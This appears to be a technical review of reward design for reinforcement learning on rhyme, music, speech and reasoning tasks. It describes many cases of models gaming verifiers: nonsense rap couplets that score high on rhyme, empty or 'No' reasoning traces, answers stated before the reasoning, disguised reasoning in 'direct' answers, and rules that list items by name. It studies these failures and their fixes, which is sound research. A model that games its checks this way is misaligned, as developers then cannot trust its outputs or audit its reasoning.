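The iris couplet reads, in translation, "Irises blooming, summer has come / Colors of a dream blooming in the field". Ogawa and Kawahara give its rhyme score as 0.224, and the two written endings share no characters, so it earns 4 + 0.90. A couplet that copies an ending gains the full 4 points for rhyme but loses all 4 to the penalty, so it scores the same as one with no rhyme. The penalty is well calibrated against this shortcut, because even a weak rhyme that isn't copied earns more.

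The collapsed output came from the researchers' own training runs, on the theme "burn". Its first line is *Honooodoruyorutobuyoru* and its second is *Kogetokutokutokutokutoku*, both in Latin letters. Read as written, each line has 12 vowels and ends in u-o-u-o-u, so the rhyme is perfect. The last five letters are "uyoru" and "utoku". These endings contain six different letters and share two of them, u and o, so J is 2/6 and the penalty is 1.33.

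That total depends on MeCab, which might not produce a reading for a long string of Latin letters. A failed reading would set the rhyme score to −1 and cap the total at −1.33. But the same trick works in ordinary Japanese script. A couplet that repeats *toku* four times in the first line and *noru* four times in the second, both written in kana (the characters that spell out sounds), has eight vowels per line, matching vowel endings and no shared characters. It would therefore earn all 8 points, more than the good couplet about boiling.

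The penalty fails here because it compares only the two line endings, so neither repetition inside a line nor meaning affects it. It also compares written characters, while the rhyme score uses sounds. Japanese words often have several spellings. For example, *bigaku* ("aesthetics") can be written with two Chinese characters or three kana, with no character in common. A model could therefore end both lines with the same word, spelled differently, and receive little or no penalty.

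One published output, on the theme of a strained back, comes close to this. Its first line ends in *zyoutai* ("state"), written in Chinese characters, and its second ends in the Latin letters "tai" after a string that the researchers could not translate. The written endings share no characters, and the rhyme score was 0.938, worth 3.75 of the 4 points.

The theme does not appear in the formula either. A couplet that scores 8 for "burn" also scores 8 for "iris", so training can reinforce the same output on every prompt. Ogawa and Kawahara sampled four outputs per theme. If three were weak honest couplets worth 4.90 and the fourth was the "toku" output at 6.67, the nonsense would get an advantage of +1.73 and each honest couplet −0.58. If the group contained the boiling couplet, training would favor that couplet instead, but full rhymes that also make sense are hard to write.

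### What the raters found

The researchers tried three learning rates. At the higher ones, the total reward sometimes rose for a while, but the model degenerated into repetitive text that had little to do with the theme. They therefore used the lowest rate and chose an early checkpoint, at step 117, for its clean format and varied outputs as well as its reward.

Three people in their twenties who regularly listen to Japanese rap then rated the model's couplets on 100 themes that were not used in training. They rated couplets from before and after reinforcement learning on three five-point scales. Rhyme length runs from 1 for a failed rhyme to 5 for a rhyme of five or more beats. The other two measure how little the rhyming parts repeat each other and how unexpected the rhyme is.

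| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rhyme length | 2.39 | 2.38 |
| Rhyme length rated 3 or more | 23% | 27% |
| Low repetition rated 3 or more | 47% | 64% |
| Unpredictability rated 3 or more | 9% | 22% |
| Collapsed outputs | 2 of 100 | 17 of 100 |

Average rhyme length did not improve, although it is the quality closest to what the rhyme term measures. Slightly more couplets had long rhymes, but slightly more also had none. A change of four percentage points among 100 couplets could easily be chance. The gains in low repetition and unpredictability were larger, and so was the rise in collapsed outputs, which include broken tags, invalid Japanese, stray Latin letters and meaningless repetition.

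The study does not establish whether the repetition penalty caused the improvement from 47% to 64%, because every reinforcement learning run included the penalty. Without it, the model might have produced far more copied endings. It might also have produced about the same number, because the practice couplets had already taught it to avoid them.

The cause of the collapse is uncertain too. The calculated totals show that the reward can favor gibberish, and the back-strain couplet is a published case of corrupted text with a high rhyme score. But an output with broken tags loses at least 2 points on the form checks, so some of the 17 failures probably earned less than an intact couplet would have. Those failures look more like unstable training than exploitation. The study does not give the total reward of each collapsed output, which would have distinguished the two causes.

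Ogawa and Kawahara suggest adding consonants to the rhyme score, since Japanese rappers also match similar consonants. This would make the score a better measure of rhyme, but a nonsense couplet can match consonants too. They also suggest having the trained model write many couplets, ranking them by the reward, and using the ranking as preference data for other training methods. The ranking would have the same fault. Based on the figures above, "toku toku" would rank higher than the couplet about irises.

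### Other verifiers for rhyme and metre

The idea of training on a rhyme check predates RLVR. *Neural Poetry* (2019) described a model that wrote three-line stanzas in the style of Dante and chose among them using scores for metre and rhyme. It also proposed using those scores as a reinforcement learning reward. *Generate and Revise* (Zugarini, Pasqualini and colleagues, 2021) used PPO to train a system to revise four-line poems, one word at a time, until they matched a rhyme scheme. The reward was +1 when the poem reached the target and −1 at every step before that, so the system learned to finish in as few steps as possible.

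This reward was only a pass-or-fail score, with no repetition penalty, but the system could produce little gibberish because reinforcement learning trained only the policy that chose which word to replace. A separate network, trained on existing poems and then frozen, proposed the new word from its context. The policy could pick a bad place to edit but could not invent a string like "tokutoku". This design is a strong form of the restriction on policies that Skalse and colleagues recommended. It also limits what the system can learn, because its vocabulary and phrasing can never be better than the frozen network's.

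A language model that writes its own text needs a different protection. *LyriCAR* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a model to translate English songs into Chinese lyrics. Three rule-based rewards covered format, syllables per line and rhyme between consecutive lines, but none penalized repeated endings. For the fourth reward, a language model judged whether the translation kept the meaning and gave it a score of −1, 0 or 1.

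The score therefore included meaning, with one gap. To save computation, the system called the judge only for translations that the rules had scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so those above 0.7 apparently received no check on their meaning. The model does not seem to have exploited this gap. Its rhyme score rose from 0.42 to 0.65, but it was trained to maximise that score, so the rise alone is little evidence of better translations. Its score on COMET, a separate measure of translation quality, also rose, from 77.4 to 81.1, whereas meaningless rhymes would have lowered it.

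Metre is easier to check in written music than in verse, because note lengths are explicit. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) trained a language model to write tunes in text notation under up to four constraints at once, such as key, metre, length and form. The metre check adds up the note lengths in each bar and compares the sum with the time signature. An untrained model with 70 billion parameters failed one such test by filling only half of every bar.

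Liu and Tang anticipated two shortcuts. The first concerned the key, which the notation declares in a header line. A program that read only the header would accept any tune with the right label. Inferring the key from the notes would avoid this, but the inferred key matched the header in only 75% of 400 existing tunes. They therefore required the header to match the request and the inferred key to be either the requested key or its relative, the major or minor key that uses the same notes.

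The second shortcut was to write a fragment. A few notes in the right key and range can satisfy two constraints without amounting to a tune, and under partial credit they would earn 0.35 out of 1 on a prompt with four constraints. The reward therefore starts with a gate, which gives 0 to any output that is not a valid musical score. The rap reward has no such gate, so a couplet with broken tags loses 2 points but can keep the rest of its reward.

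Training with the full reward raised the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint from 6.8% to 58.0%. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the share was 54.5%, and 55% of the groups in the first 50 updates had no variance in reward. Removing or reweighting any one component of the full reward lowered the result to between 50.2% and 55.3%. The rap study has no such comparison. The tune study used the same verifiers for the reward and the final score, so its figures measure compliance, not whether the tunes are worth hearing. For example, the form check requires the B section of an AABA tune to differ from the A section, but changing a single note is enough to pass.

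For Greek verse, training on a rhyme verifier is still a proposal. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, built a rule-based program that finds the stressed syllable in each line ending and compares the sounds from there on. Greek spelling marks stress with an accent, which makes pronunciation easier to work out than in Japanese. They used the program while generating poems, where it lists the faults in a draft and the model tries again, up to 15 times. On 26 requests for particular kinds of rhyme, this raised the share of valid poems from 3.8% to 73.1% for Claude 3.7 and from 0% to 42.3% for GPT-4o, both older models.

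Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina suggest using the same program as a reward to fine-tune a smaller model, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Phonological Feedback. Even without this reward, the models in their experiments made up words when ordinary vocabulary did not supply the required rhyme. Some were clever, such as *pyrafi* for "fire-colored", formed like the Greek word for "gold-colored". Others, such as *tsinglo*, had no recoverable meaning. They regard much of this as poetic creativity, and in a single poem it may be. But the program has no dictionary, so a reward based on it would reinforce both kinds of word equally, on every poem in the training set.

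### Speech scored by a recogniser

Text-to-speech systems are a close parallel and have been studied in many more experiments. Like language models, recent systems generate a sequence of tokens. These tokens stand for short stretches of sound, and a decoder turns them into audio. To reward clear pronunciation, developers run the audio through a speech recogniser, compare the transcript with the text the system was supposed to read, and give a higher reward for fewer errors.

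The comparison is a fixed rule, but the recogniser is a neural network trained on recordings. It normally gives the same transcript for the same audio, so the score is repeatable. But nobody wrote its rules for turning sound into text, so a developer cannot read the code to find out which strange noises it would accept. The rap scorer partly shares this problem, because MeCab uses a statistical model to choose among possible readings, and Ogawa and Kawahara name slang and ambiguous characters as weak points.

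A recogniser can also hide pronunciation errors. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, point out that an ordinary Japanese recogniser may write the intended word even when the speaker has mispronounced it. The transcript then matches, and the mispronounced speech gets full reward. They replaced this recogniser with one that writes kana, so a wrong reading of a Chinese character appears as a wrong spelling.

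With the stricter score and no KL penalty, the average output more than doubled in length within the first few thousand steps. In an otherwise identical run with the ordinary recogniser, length changed only moderately. Zhu and colleagues do not establish why the outputs grew, but the comparison shows that replacing the recogniser can change which degenerate behavior appears, even when the new one measures the target better.

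A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 largely stopped the growth, and the selected version produced speech 98.5% as long as the original model's. The penalty works well here because the original model already speaks at a natural pace, so staying near it preserves that pace, which the transcript does not measure. The rap study used only a coefficient of 0.001, so it is unknown whether a larger one would have prevented the collapse.

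Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model had only learned to exploit the recogniser used in training. They transcribed the same speech with a second recogniser, not used in training. Errors on the target characters fell by 33% with the first recogniser and 31% with the second. The gap is small, so most of the improvement must be in the pronunciation itself. Automatic measures of sound quality and similarity to the speaker's voice stayed about the same.

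Slow speech is a related failure. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, describe a tendency of speech models to slow down during reinforcement learning because recognisers make fewer mistakes on slow speech. Their remedy is a term that compares each output with the median length of its group:

duration reward = −|length − median length| / median length

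In a group with a median of 200 tokens, an output of 260 tokens loses 0.3. Adding this term lowered the word error rate from 3.38% to 3.33% in Chinese and from 5.40% to 5.28% in English, and made the voice slightly more similar to the target speaker's. Gao and colleagues say that it also prevented the speech from slowing down, but they don't report speaking rates.

The term only removes the benefit of being slower than the other outputs in the group. If all the outputs slow down together, the median moves with them and the penalty stays at zero. Unlike the group median, a KL penalty or a comparison with the length of a real recording provides a fixed reference point.

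Speech can also stop too early. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, used no recogniser in training. Their reward was the probability the original model assigned to the whole token sequence, raised to the power 1/T to exaggerate the differences between likely and unlikely sequences. In some runs, the outputs suddenly became much shorter, and the audio ended before the text did.

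The formula favours shorter outputs because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token can only lower it. If a token has probability 0.5 and T is 0.5, leaving it out multiplies the reward by four. Liu and colleagues responded by starting with T = 1 and lowering it gradually, and by raising the learning rate slowly at first and reducing it later. The evidence is better for the learning-rate schedule, since sudden shortening was more common without it. When T was not changed gradually, training looked if anything more stable, although the final model was no better. On a set of difficult sentences, their method cut character errors from 13.7% to 6.5%, measured by a recogniser that had not supplied the reward.

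Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes the advantage of short outputs but can favor predictable ones. In *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to replace words in an existing recording and rewarded it for edits that a separate speech model gave a high average log-probability. They warn that this reward alone could favor silence or repetition, since both are highly predictable, but they did not test this by training a model on that reward alone.

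Their design uses the recogniser to help prevent exploitation. An edit receives no reward unless its word error rate is at most 20% and its length is within 20% of the original segment's. If it passes both tests, it receives the likelihood reward plus a reward for a low error rate. Silence fails the first test, and endless repetition normally fails both. Reinforcement learning with this reward reduced the word error rate for deletions from 7.4% to 6.9% on the simpler of two test sets, and listeners rated the results slightly more natural. Both rewards and both tests were used together, so the result does not isolate the tests' effect.

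*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) applies the same remedy to acted speech. Its main reward measures whether the delivery suits the character's style. Training on style alone risks what the paper calls "expressive gibberish", so the reward drops to zero when the recogniser's error rate exceeds a threshold.

This is almost the gate that the rap reward lacks, but it does not transfer directly. A recogniser can check a speech system's output against the text it was given to read, but a lyric generator is given only a theme, which many different couplets would suit. A gate against "toku toku" would have to test whether the lines are intelligible Japanese and relate to the theme, which can't be checked against a transcript.

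## Correct answers with empty reasoning

Verifiers in mathematics, medicine and logic often check only the final answer and ignore the reasoning trace, which is the working that the model writes before the answer. A response with the right answer therefore passes even if its trace is empty, false or irrelevant.

To see what this leaves unconstrained, split each output into a trace r and an answer. For one prompt x, the expected reward is

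J = Σ π(r|x) · P(right answer | x, r), summed over every trace r

Under a pass-or-fail score, the content of a reasoning trace matters only because it changes the probability of a right answer. Training favours traces that raise this probability. A careful proof and the word "No" earn the same reward on average if they make a right answer equally likely.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked when a pass-or-fail reward produces reasoning, since a thinking step earns no reward itself and changes nothing outside the model. They proved that, for an idealised agent, this depends on the policy at the start of training. Thinking has to improve on what the policy would otherwise have done next.

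Developers often want to read the trace too, so they add a format reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a common version that weights accuracy and format equally and requires the model to put its reasoning between two tags. A program can easily find the tags, but the model can put any text between them.

### Traces that shrink to nothing

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model for cybersecurity work, such as matching a reported software flaw to the type of weakness behind it. The model first learned to write reasoning traces from about two million examples. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, sampling five outputs per prompt and giving each a pass-or-fail reward for its final answer. The model still produced correct answers, but its traces became empty or nonsensical, and some outputs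 lacked the tags. In the report's example, the whole trace is the word "No", whatever the prompt.

The response to empty reasoning was a format penalty. A program now checks that the tags are present and that the trace between them is neither very short nor repetitive.

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a verifier that checked only the answer and to GRPO's loss, which they say favours short outputs. The second cause is doubtful. The original GRPO averages the loss over each output's tokens, so a token in a 10-token output counts 50 times as much as one in a 500-token output. This strengthens both the reward for short passes and the penalty for short failures, and the two effects cancel on average if short and long outputs pass equally often.

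Reasoning traces have also collapsed under algorithms that treat length differently. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each output. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The reasoning tag and the "Answer:" label each earned 0.5 points if present and lost 0.5 if missing.

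Near step 24,000, the outputs suddenly became very long and the reward dropped sharply. Output length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. Nine tokens is enough for the tags and the prediction, so the model received the full format reward without reasoning.

The reward values may explain this. Training cut outputs off at 3,600 tokens, so a runaway trace may never have reached an answer. Such an output would score about −3, while a blind guess between two ideas, in the correct format, averages +1. Once long traces had become unreliable, a prediction without reasoning was much safer, and the reward gave the model no incentive to start reasoning again.

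Starting reinforcement learning from a model already trained on written reasoning traces kept the reasoning coherent in the DAPO run, but not in the run with Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to remove GRPO's length bias. In the Dr. GRPO run, the traces shrank over training into superficial justifications. Some outputs preferred an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

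### Early answers and misplaced reasoning

A trace can also be full of text and still contribute nothing to the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first described two such patterns in medical questions in *Med-RLVR*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with no instruction training, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. An output in the wrong format earned −1, a wrong answer 0 and a right answer 1.

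The model first learned the format, and its reasoning became more concise. Then the traces shortened drastically and began with the answer. A trace might open with "The correct answer is C" and then explain the choice. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped the model choose it. It could still lead the model to change its answer, but Zhang and colleagues saw no self-checking in the traces.

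The researchers suspect that multiple-choice questions encourage this pattern, because the options are already in the prompt. A blind guess among six options passes about 17% of the time, while one at a number like 79.637 almost never does, so early answers on these questions earn some reward from the start of training. When the researchers tried to penalize the pattern, the model learned other wordings that gave the answer away early. Penalizing wrong answers made the pattern more common and slightly lowered accuracy.

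Later in the same run, the model worked through the options one by one before the opening reasoning tag and put only its conclusion, such as "Obstruction of the cystic duct", inside the tags. This fault is milder because the reasoning still comes before the answer and may have improved it, but anyone who reads only the tagged section sees a single phrase. In the last stage, the model put its reasoning back inside the tags, although some outputs still showed signs of exploitation. Tarek and Beheshti later designed penalties for both patterns.

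The model still improved. On 818 health questions from a different benchmark, it was about eight percentage points more accurate than a model trained to imitate the answers directly.

Models also exploit format rules in ways other than these two. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Under the early rules, models skipped the reasoning section, reasoned inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly, or copied a placeholder such as "thinking process here". The researchers tightened the rules until each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order. The final model's outputs grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens, and its average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%.

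Logic-RL describes its final reward as nearly unhackable, but that is probably due in part to the task. A puzzle with seven islanders, each either a knight or a knave, has 128 possible answers, so a random guess passes less than 1% of the time. Careful deduction raises the pass rate so much that rewarding correct answers is enough to encourage it.

A reward for *not* reasoning can fail in the same way. Hybrid models can either write a long reasoning trace or answer directly, and some developers give correct direct answers a higher reward to save computing time. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the software tells the two modes apart. The software often checks only the first token, and counts an output as direct if that token is the tag that closes the reasoning section. A model can write that tag, reason at length anyway, and still receive the higher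 reward. In an early version of one such model, AutoThink, the supposedly direct answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its openly reasoned answers.

*AdaptThink* (2025) used a single token limit for all direct answers, but a limit generous enough for a hard problem leaves room for hidden reasoning on an easy one. Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the solutions the model wrote after its reasoning trace when it reasoned openly about that question. A direct answer within the limit scored 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and a longer direct answer scored −2. An openly reasoned answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

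Direct answers to AIME 2024 problems then averaged 995 tokens, although the model answered directly in only 1.7% of its attempts. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0% while its average output fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. A length limit suits this purpose because the designers wanted to reduce the number of tokens, and the limit applies to that number directly.

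### Lists of labels in place of a rule

In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, the exploit is in the answer itself. In the smallest example, train0 carries a red car and goes east, and train1 carries a blue car and goes west. The original check compares only the labels, so it accepts both the rule that trains with a red car go east and the bare statement "train0 is eastbound".

The researchers' second check tests the answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name, while colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same. The red-car rule still works on the copy, but the statement about train0 fails. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. Comparing the answer with a reference rule would not solve this problem, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

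Renaming the cars matters as much as renaming the trains. GPT-5 once produced what looked like a rule, with a variable and a condition, but the condition listed individual cars, so that a train was eastbound if it had this car, or that one, and so on. Each car belongs to only one train, so this was equivalent to listing the trains, but it would have passed a test that renamed only the trains.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table shows results for the 250 hardest. The last column is the sum of the two before it, and is the score each model would have received if only its labels had been checked.

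| Model | General rules | Shortcuts | Total passing the label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The label check would have ranked GPT-5 nano above GPT-5, although nano was the weakest of the GPT-5 models at finding rules. Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles and became common as the puzzles got harder. They also increased with reasoning effort. Across all four tiers, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

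Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. No model trained without it took any, including GPT-4o, which failed almost all the hard puzzles, so difficulty alone does not produce the behavior. But GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, two Olmo-3 models took none despite RLVR training, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing the two larger Olmo models is more informative, because Olmo-3.1 had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 but more of it, and the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13.

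A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the original label check and the other with the renamed puzzle. They scored both copies on both checks throughout, on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the label check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. With the renamed puzzle as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

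This is one pair of runs on one small model and one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the verifier. The label check was enough to teach the model the shortcut, which the renamed check did not reward.

The repair changed the verifier's definition of a correct answer and added no new term to the reward, so there is no weight to tune. It requires one more run of the checker, on the renamed puzzle. Answers that list trains by name fail there, and so does the disguised version, which lists cars. If the designer had instead kept the label check and subtracted points for naming a train, the disguised version would have escaped the penalty, and the designer would also have had to decide how large to make it.

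Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks a property that must hold across related inputs, which helps when no one can list every correct output in advance (*ALBI*, 2026). *ALBI* renames the relations in a logic puzzle and requires a system to still solve it.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A long rule could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colours and lengths, and it would still pass on the renamed copy because those attributes haven't changed. Catching such a rule would require testing it on trains the model hasn't seen. The method also needs an answer that can be applied to a second case, such as a rule, a formula or a program. The answer 79.637 is correct whether it came from careful arithmetic or a lucky guess, and renaming the problem can't show which.

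### When a short trace is simply efficient

If a model's answers are just as good without a reasoning trace, the trace wastes computing time, and a model that stops writing it is arguably not exploiting anything.

Several experiments support this. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model read several candidate solutions to a problem and gave a final answer. Its reasoning traces shrank quickly during training, often to a copy of the placeholder in the instructions, one of the exploits Xie and colleagues list. A version trained with no trace was only slightly less accurate. *GenCLS++* (2025) reports similar results for text classification, where outputs sometimes shortened rapidly and written rationales did not seem to improve accuracy. For a small vision-language model in *Think or Not?* (2025), 52.1% of answers were correct with or without the trace,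 and another 14.5% were correct only without it.

Answer-only rewards can also bring reasoning back when it helps. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, where the software supplies an empty reasoning section. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on length. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and the average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens as the model began to reason in the visible answer. Words and phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", became ten times as frequent.

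The researchers then tested whether this reasoning caused the gain. They identified a small part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes its two modes and reset it to its original values while the trained model wrote. This removed 75% of the improvement. Long working helps in competition mathematics, so the same kind of reward that left the security model's traces empty led this model to write out its reasoning.

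In the forecasting study by Mule and colleagues, the most accurate model on the main test set was trained by imitation to give the label with no trace. It scored 77.1%, while the reinforcement learning models scored between 68.9% and 72.7%. These models differ in training method as well as in whether they write a trace, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning lowered accuracy. On a test set built by other researchers, the label-only model fell to 63.4%. The best result there, 67.5%, came from the Dr. GRPO model, whose traces had shrunk to superficial justifications, so accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

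If the designer values only the answer, an empty trace is efficient as long as the model stays accurate on the questions it will face in use. A developer can test this by training a second model to answer directly and comparing the two on new questions, with easy and hard ones scored separately. The separation matters because the benefit of thinking can depend on difficulty. *AdaptThink* found that thinking raised the pass rate on fewer than half of the mathematics problems at the four easier levels, but clearly helped on hard ones.

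If people need to read the trace, an empty one is a failure however accurate the answers are. Yang and colleagues wanted security analysts to be able to audit the model's logic, because a correct identification with faulty reasoning can still lead an analyst to the wrong countermeasure. In their setting, "No" is exploitation, as it is in the forecasting study, where the reward gave a full point for format and the researchers wanted interpretable reasons.

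Even a long and factually correct reasoning trace may fail to support its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied answers that models reached by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula when the problem called for a derivation. A panel of language models, calibrated against expert labels, flagged such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Among answers marked correct on the harder problems, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% depending on the model. These figures are rough because the panel missed 39% of expert-confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions.

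Whether the researchers count a technique as a shortcut depends on how it is used. Trying out candidate roots is legitimate if the search covers every possibility, but checking one remembered candidate against one condition is not, because other candidates might satisfy it too.

Whether a shortcut is a failure depends on the solution's purpose, as the main example from Ren and colleagues shows. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested the numbers near 200,162, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer. The method is therefore efficient and fully checked for someone who just needs the primes, even though it fails as an examination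 of number theory.

### What a length check can establish

The simplest guard against empty reasoning traces is a minimum length. *TwiSTAR* (2026), which trains a recommendation system, gives +1 for a tagged reasoning section of at least 20 characters and −1 otherwise. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires 100 characters to stop models from writing almost nothing before the answer.

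Such a rule guarantees some text, which is enough to exclude "No". It also keeps the model writing before it answers, so useful reasoning has a chance to appear and earn reward. But the placeholder "reasoning process here" is 22 characters long and would pass the first of these checks. After Mule and colleagues penalized outputs shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, their model repeated three or four sentences and then gave its prediction. Repetition checks would catch that, but they would miss a paragraph of varied, irrelevant prose.

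A short trace doesn't prove that the model did no reasoning, because a model also computes internally as it produces each token. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites work in which a model gradually trained to drop its written steps still solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems with no visible working. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning at a 50% success rate. For frontier models, that length has doubled about every 373 days. A nine-token answer from a strong model may therefore reflect more reasoning than a page from a weak one, but nobody can inspect that reasoning.

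Some designers score the content of the trace instead. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies a score for the reasoning by a score for the answer in the main part of its reward, so an empty or irrelevant trace reduces that part to zero even when the answer is right. This is closer to what the designer wants, but counting characters is not enough to judge relevance and logic, and approving a bad trace by mistake creates a new false positive.

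Even a relevant and logical trace may have had no influence on the answer, as with the medical explanations that followed "The correct answer is C". Testing for influence requires intervening on the trace. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), for example, is based on cutting the trace short to see how early the model can give the right answer.

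## Building a composite reward

A designer can build a composite reward in five steps:

1. List the known shortcuts.
2. Write one check for each.
3. Choose how the checks combine with the main score.
4. Set the weights.
5. Score hand-made outputs, bad and good, before training.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 3 and 4. Even a check that reliably detects a shortcut can fail to discourage it if the penalty is smaller than the reward gained from the shortcut.

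### From shortcuts to checks

A designer can start with the shortcuts in published failures, such as placeholder text in the reasoning section, a list of labels instead of a rule, or a repeated line ending that counts as a rhyme. Other shortcuts are specific to the task, and short trial runs can reveal them. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on each reward term alone and measure how far it drifts from its starting point. They expect an exploitable term to pull the model further, so they use the drift to decide which term to trust. The outputs of such runs also show a designer what each term encourages on its own. When Li, Woo and colleagues trained on several terms together, a reward for short answers led to bare guesses a few tokens long, and a reward for fast programs led to programs that exited at once without solving the problem.

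Each check should target one shortcut, so the designer can measure how often it catches that shortcut and how often it wrongly flags legitimate outputs.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that one accurate check can largely prevent an exploit. They trained a Llama model to translate English into Chinese, scoring it on accuracy and readability. The readability scorer scored text that was not Chinese highly, and the share of such outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. They then added a heavy penalty for any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese, and the share fell to 1.2%. With the penalty, a language model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 33.2% without it. Few shortcuts are as easy to detect as the wrong language, so how the scores are combined usually matters more than it did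 here.

### Sum, gate, cap and per-prompt assignment

A weighted sum multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. Every term affects the reward for every output, so a model can, for example, learn the required format before it can solve the problems. But a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. In *SAIL-RL*, multiplying the reasoning and answer scores instead of adding them raised the result on the MathVision benchmark by 3.3 percentage points.

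Li and colleagues proved that an equally weighted sum can favour the easier of two goals even when both are legitimate. In one of their settings, a careful answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so it earns 1.01 on average if correctness and brevity are each worth 1. A short guess always earns the 1 for brevity and is correct 10% of the time, so it averages 1.10. In their idealised version of GRPO, the policy ends up producing only short guesses, even if it started out preferring careful answers.

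A lower weight on brevity would reverse this result, but the safe weight depends on how hard the problems are. In the same model, the weight has to be smaller than the success rate of careful answers that are not short, which is 0.9 in this example but might be 0.1 on hard problems. This may be why Li and colleagues found that a weight safe for one size of model failed for another. In their experiments, lowering the weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

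A gate removes the trade-off by withholding reward unless a condition holds. Some gates test validity, like the one in Liu and Tang's music reward. Others reward a secondary quality only when the main task succeeds. If brevity counts only in correct answers, the short guess in the example receives 0.20 and the careful answer still receives 1.01. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this kind of gate had a 58.1% chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts, compared with 22.0% under the sum. The gated model's responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

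*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 50.2%, while the share of overlong responses fell from 85.6% to 2.1%. Reducing the length term's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the overlong share by less than half a percentage point. Giving the length point only when the answer was correct raised accuracy to 53.3%, but also raised the overlong share to 29.2%.

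*H²R* (2026) tested a reward with a correctness gate, which gave wrong answers 0 and right answers 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for their working. Accuracy was 45.65% with the gate, 41.30% with a softened gate and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong answers that scored highly for their working was 0% with the gate, 18.7% with the softened gate and 34.2% with no gate.

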